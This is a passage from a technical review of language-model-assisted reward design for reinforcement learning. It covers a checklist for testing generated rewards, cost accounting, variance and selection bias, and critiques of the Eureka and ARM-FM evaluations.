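| Dense reward for 50 steps, then the task-like reward | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Dense reward for 100 steps, then the task-like reward | 0.233 | 0.089 |

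The 50-step warm-up looks best, especially at the end of training, but its advantage in best score over the first row could easily be chance (p = 0.305). A separate eight-run experiment that switched rewards at step 50 averaged a best score of only 0.18. The tests were not reliable until step 1,000, long after the switch, so reliable test results cannot have determined its timing.

With rewards written by a language model, the same warm-up raised the best score from 0.211 to 0.639 in one set of candidates but only from 0.145 to 0.207 in another. Two other tasks gave no useful comparison, because every method reached the maximum score on one and almost none on the other.

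RHyVE's experiments give a good reason not to discard a reward after one test on an untrained agent, but they don't establish when to switch rewards. The method suits small sets of candidate rewards. With ten candidates on the drawer task, the tests identified the best one only half the time.

### An order for the checks

*Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes five kinds of evidence about a reward: that it has the right format, that it runs, that it represents the task, that it produces the right behaviour, and that it has formal guarantees. Most of the early checks take seconds, so it makes sense to finish them before training.

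1. **Run the code on recorded steps.** The recordings should reach every branch, and every component should be above or below zero at least once.
2. **Calculate the most reward available without finishing.** Include bonuses for staying still, going in circles, and stopping just short of the goal. If this exceeds the reward for finishing, repair the reward now.
3. **Score whole recorded episodes.** A success should earn more than a near miss. If no recordings of success exist, a short script or a person at the controls can often produce one.
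4. **Train briefly on the task's own reward.** This gives the baseline that the generated reward has to beat. On LavaGap and FourRooms, the best decision was to stop here.
5. **Train briefly on two or three generated rewards.** Log success, each component and the furthest stage reached. If success is still rising at the end, extend the run before rewriting anything.
6. **Watch several episodes.** Include those with the highest reward, and compare them with the instruction rather than with the success test.
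7. **Change one thing in the best reward and repeat the short run.** Keep the old version if the new one does worse. If two or three repairs fail, start again with a new reward, which costs little. Wang and colleagues spent about $9.49 on 462 successful model calls, or two cents each.
8. **Train in full with several random seeds.** If a reward that passed every earlier check works with only some of them, look at the learning algorithm and the length of training before editing the reward again.

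## Judging whether a reported result holds

A reward that passes all of these checks works on one task with one learner. Researchers usually claim more, for example that their method writes better rewards than experts do. To judge such a claim, readers need to know what kind of evidence supports it, how much compute the search used, and how much luck and selection raised the score.

### Five kinds of evidence

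Each of the five kinds of evidence in *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* needs its own test. For each kind, the table gives a test and a fault in a cube-lifting reward that the test could miss.

| Evidence | Test | Fault that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Format: the output parses | Check syntax, names and types, or that every reward in a reward machine belongs to an existing transition | The code divides by zero when the hand touches the cube |
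| Execution: it runs safely | Run it on recorded steps and look for undefined, infinite or extreme values | It measures sideways movement instead of height |
| Meaning: it ranks states correctly | Score pairs of states that differ only in whether the cube is high enough | Some state outside the recordings earns even more |
| Behaviour: maximising it produces what the designer wanted | Train an agent on it and watch the agent | The agent fails with a cube of another size |
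| Structure: it has properties that someone can prove | Prove a limit on the total reward, or show that it is potential-based shaping | The potential tracks the wrong cube |

A reward can pass any one of these tests and still have a fault that another would catch. When Wang and colleagues compared models, their checks rejected 29 of DeepSeek V4 Pro's 109 attempts, mostly because the system could not extract a function or the code imported a forbidden library. The checks rejected none of Haiku 4.5's attempts, but DeepSeek's first DoorKey rewards led to more successful agents than Haiku's. An agent can also behave well when part of its reward is wrong. One of Eureka's simulated hands learned to turn objects even though its speed penalty worked backwards. A reward that ranks recorded states correctly still needs to be tested in training, because an agent in training seeks out states that the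 reward overrates.

Evidence about behaviour also depends on how it is measured. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which introduces BIRD, a benchmark for systems that write and revise rewards, reports results on the walking and crawling tasks of HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks. Of 67 trained policies, 9 earned more than 75% of HumanoidBench's own reward, but two of the researchers watched the videos and judged all nine unnatural. Two scripted policies earned about as much by hopping backwards and by rocking in place.

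In a simulated care task, a robot that had to scratch a patient's itch also scored well, even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The benchmark's main score did not reflect this force, and a video might not have shown it either.

### Counting the full cost

The August 2026 review divides the cost of an automatically designed reward into four parts:

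C_total = C_model + C_search + C_policy + C_human

C_model covers calls to the foundation model. C_search covers generating, testing and choosing candidate rewards, C_policy covers training the final policy, and C_human covers human work.

Suppose a system tests 20 candidate rewards for 10,000 steps each, then trains a policy on the winner for 100,000 steps. A learning curve for the final policy shows 100,000 steps, but the system used

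20 × 10,000 + 100,000 = 300,000.

If the automated system uses 300,000 steps and the hand-written reward gets only 100,000, a fairer test would give the hand-written reward 300,000 as well, either in one long run or to try several versions. *RDA* similarly gives its weakest baseline, agents with the sparse reward, the same computational budget as the full system. This kind of control can reverse a conclusion, as it did for Wang and colleagues' Hopper robot.

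The four resources are measured in different units, so listing them separately is clearer than converting them to money. Human work is the easiest to leave out. Researchers who rewrite the prompt several times, watch videos and throw out implausible candidates have spent time on reward design, even if they never wrote any reward code.

### Two sources of chance

A language model may write a good reward on one attempt and a bad one on the next. Training on the same reward can also succeed with one random seed and fail with another. An experiment that trains ten agents on a single generated reward measures only the variation between seeds.

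A result can look reliable across training seeds even when the method often generates rewards that fail. Suppose half of all generated rewards lead to 100% success and half to 0%, whatever the training seed. Ten agents trained on one of the good rewards will all succeed, but the next user has only an even chance of getting a reward that works. DoorKey on the 8×8 grid comes close to this. When Wang and colleagues trained ten agents on one generated reward, the success rates had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. With ten generated rewards and a single training seed, the standard deviation was 47.5 points.

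Let g be the standard deviation between rewards and t the standard deviation between training runs on the same reward. If a researcher generates n rewards and trains m agents on each, the standard error of the average result is

√(g²/n + t²/(nm)).

Suppose scores vary with a standard deviation of g = 40 points between generated rewards and t = 10 points between training runs on the same reward. Testing one reward with ten training runs then estimates the method's average score with a standard error of about 40 points. Testing ten rewards with one run each takes the same amount of training and lowers the standard error to about 13 points. Extra runs on one reward can never bring the error below g.

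If a system searches for rewards, each of the n rewards has to come from a separate complete search. Liu and colleagues ran MLREF's search three times per task, kept the best reward and trained five agents on it. They counted all three searches in the training budget, so the comparison of amounts of training is fair. But the five agents show only how reliable training is with the best of three rewards, and someone who runs a single search should expect worse results. If each search had a 50% chance of success, the best of three would succeed 87.5% of the time.

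### Overfitting to the selection score

Choosing the candidate with the highest score also favours candidates that scored well by luck. Suppose 16 candidates all have a true success rate of 50%, and random variation in training gives their measured rates a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest measured rate will be about 68% on average. With 80 candidates it will be about 74%. Retraining the winner and using only the new runs removes this bias, and in this example those runs would average about 50%.

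A reward may be better only under the conditions of the search, and new runs under those conditions won't reveal this. A DoorKey reward that gives the agent a bonus for moving right may work well on every layout in the search because the goal is always on the right. A reward chosen after short training runs may favour fast early progress over the best final policy. The remedy is to keep some layouts, tasks and seeds out of the search and use them only for the final result. It also helps to measure something that played no part in the selection, such as the force on the patient's arm.

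The design of the search method can overfit in the same way. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces a method called ERA-U, which was developed by testing 24 configurations on four robot-arm tasks. In a comparison with earlier methods on 21 tasks, ERA-U ranked second, behind one of its own variants. The ranking held when those four tasks were excluded, and again when all seven tasks used at any point in development were excluded. Without those checks, the result could have reflected tuning to the benchmark.

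### How well Eureka's comparison holds up

Ma and colleagues reported the best result of Eureka's five searches, which tried up to 400 candidate rewards per task. They used the same task score to choose the reward and to report the result, which fits their goal of maximising that score. But each expert-written reward was fixed rather than revised in response to 400 training results. The experts probably did some trial and error of their own, though there's no record of how much.

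The five searches could also take up to 40 GPU-days per task. The expert's reward needed only its final training runs and an unknown amount of the expert's time.

Other parts of the comparison favoured the experts. The learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the expert-written rewards, and Ma and colleagues did not change them for Eureka. They also ran five new training runs on each final reward, which removed most of the effect of luck in selecting it.

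The 95% confidence intervals for the two-handed tasks come from those final runs, so they reflect random variation in training but not how much a second set of five searches would differ. Each run's score is the highest of ten checkpoints saved during training. All methods had ten checkpoints, but taking the highest helps a policy with unstable performance more than a steady one, and average performance rose less smoothly with Eureka's rewards than with the experts' rewards.

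The result is less likely to depend on these particular benchmarks for two reasons. First, both benchmarks appeared around or after September 2021, when GPT-4's training data ends, so GPT-4 probably knew little about them. Second, Ma and colleagues also tried Eureka on a humanoid in another simulator, changing only a formatting instruction in the prompts. Its reward led to a forward speed of 7.68, compared with 5.92 for the official one. Newer language models have probably seen the original benchmarks, and possibly the experts' rewards, so the first reason doesn't apply to recent results on the same tasks.

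The evidence is good that a large search with GPT-4 could find rewards that train better policies than the published ones. It doesn't show that GPT-4 designs rewards better than an expert who has the same number of training runs. In the kettle task, one round of revision greatly improved the expert's reward, which suggests that such an expert would also have improved on the published rewards.

### How well ARM-FM's evaluation holds up

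Creus Castanyer and colleagues averaged ARM-FM's results over three training seeds. With three runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations to either side of the average, so a standard deviation of 10 points would mean an interval of about 25 points each way. Three runs are enough to support the result on the hard MiniGrid tasks, where the gap was nearly total, but they are weak support for the smaller differences on the robot tasks.

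All three agents on a task trained with the same machine, which a person had corrected for some tasks. The results across seeds therefore don't measure how often GPT-4o would write a working machine.

The test on 1,000 XLand-MiniGrid tasks measured generation, but with open models instead of GPT-4o. The judge, Qwen3-30B, had not written any of the machines, but some of the models under test were also Qwen models and may have been prone to the same errors. The main multi-task experiment trained agents on only ten of the tasks, so the judge's assessment is the only evidence for most of the 1,000.

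Checking 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand would have shown how far to trust it. If 90 of them matched human verdicts, the margin of error on that agreement rate would be about six points. Because XLand-MiniGrid defines its goals formally, a program could also test on recorded episodes whether each machine reaches its final stage exactly when the agent reaches the goal.

The baselines limit the conclusion further, because none of them used reward code. The generated machines were much better than a sparse reward on several tasks, but the results don't show that GPT-4o's knowledge is more useful as a machine than as an ordinary reward function.

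The paper is unusually open about the human work involved, though it doesn't report how long the corrections took. It also prints the DoorKey prompts and six reward machines, so readers can find the positive cycle in the robot-arm machine.

### The missing comparison between forms

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare reward code, learned reward models, goal phrases and reward machines under the same budget. The evidence for choosing between them comes from separate papers with different tasks, learners and amounts of training. PRM4RL compared its method with reward code and a modified ELLM, but only its own agents received both its progress reward and the wording of each subtask.

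BIRD comes closest. It gives six published methods the same policy-training budget on four groups of tasks, but they all revise reward code. *REvolve* did best on every group except HumanoidBench, where *RDA* led, and there were no other consistent differences. The researchers also tested 30 design choices. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the policy from the point in training when its generated reward was highest
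- summarising the feedback
- judging candidates by task success
- including four turns of history in the prompt

A fair comparison between forms would use one foundation model, one learning algorithm and the same access to the environment's variables. Each form would get the same total number of training steps, including any used for search, and the same amount of human time. Either all policies or none should receive the current stage of the task. Otherwise a reward machine could score higher because its agent has better information, even if its rewards are no better.

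### What to disclose

The review's reporting requirements and the problems in these two evaluations suggest that a paper should disclose:

- the exact model, date of use, sampling settings and prompts, including any example rewards or environment code
- how many candidates the model wrote, how many failed to run, how many needed repair, and the final reward or machine in full
- the number of model calls, and the training steps used for the search and for the final policy, with the same figures for every baseline
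- the number of complete searches and the number of training runs per final reward, with the result of every search as well as the best
- which tasks, seeds and scores guided the selection, and which played no part in it
- who tuned the learning algorithm, and for which reward
- all human work, including prompt changes, corrections and discarded candidates
- which of the five kinds of evidence the tests provide, with videos of typical episodes and of those with the highest reward
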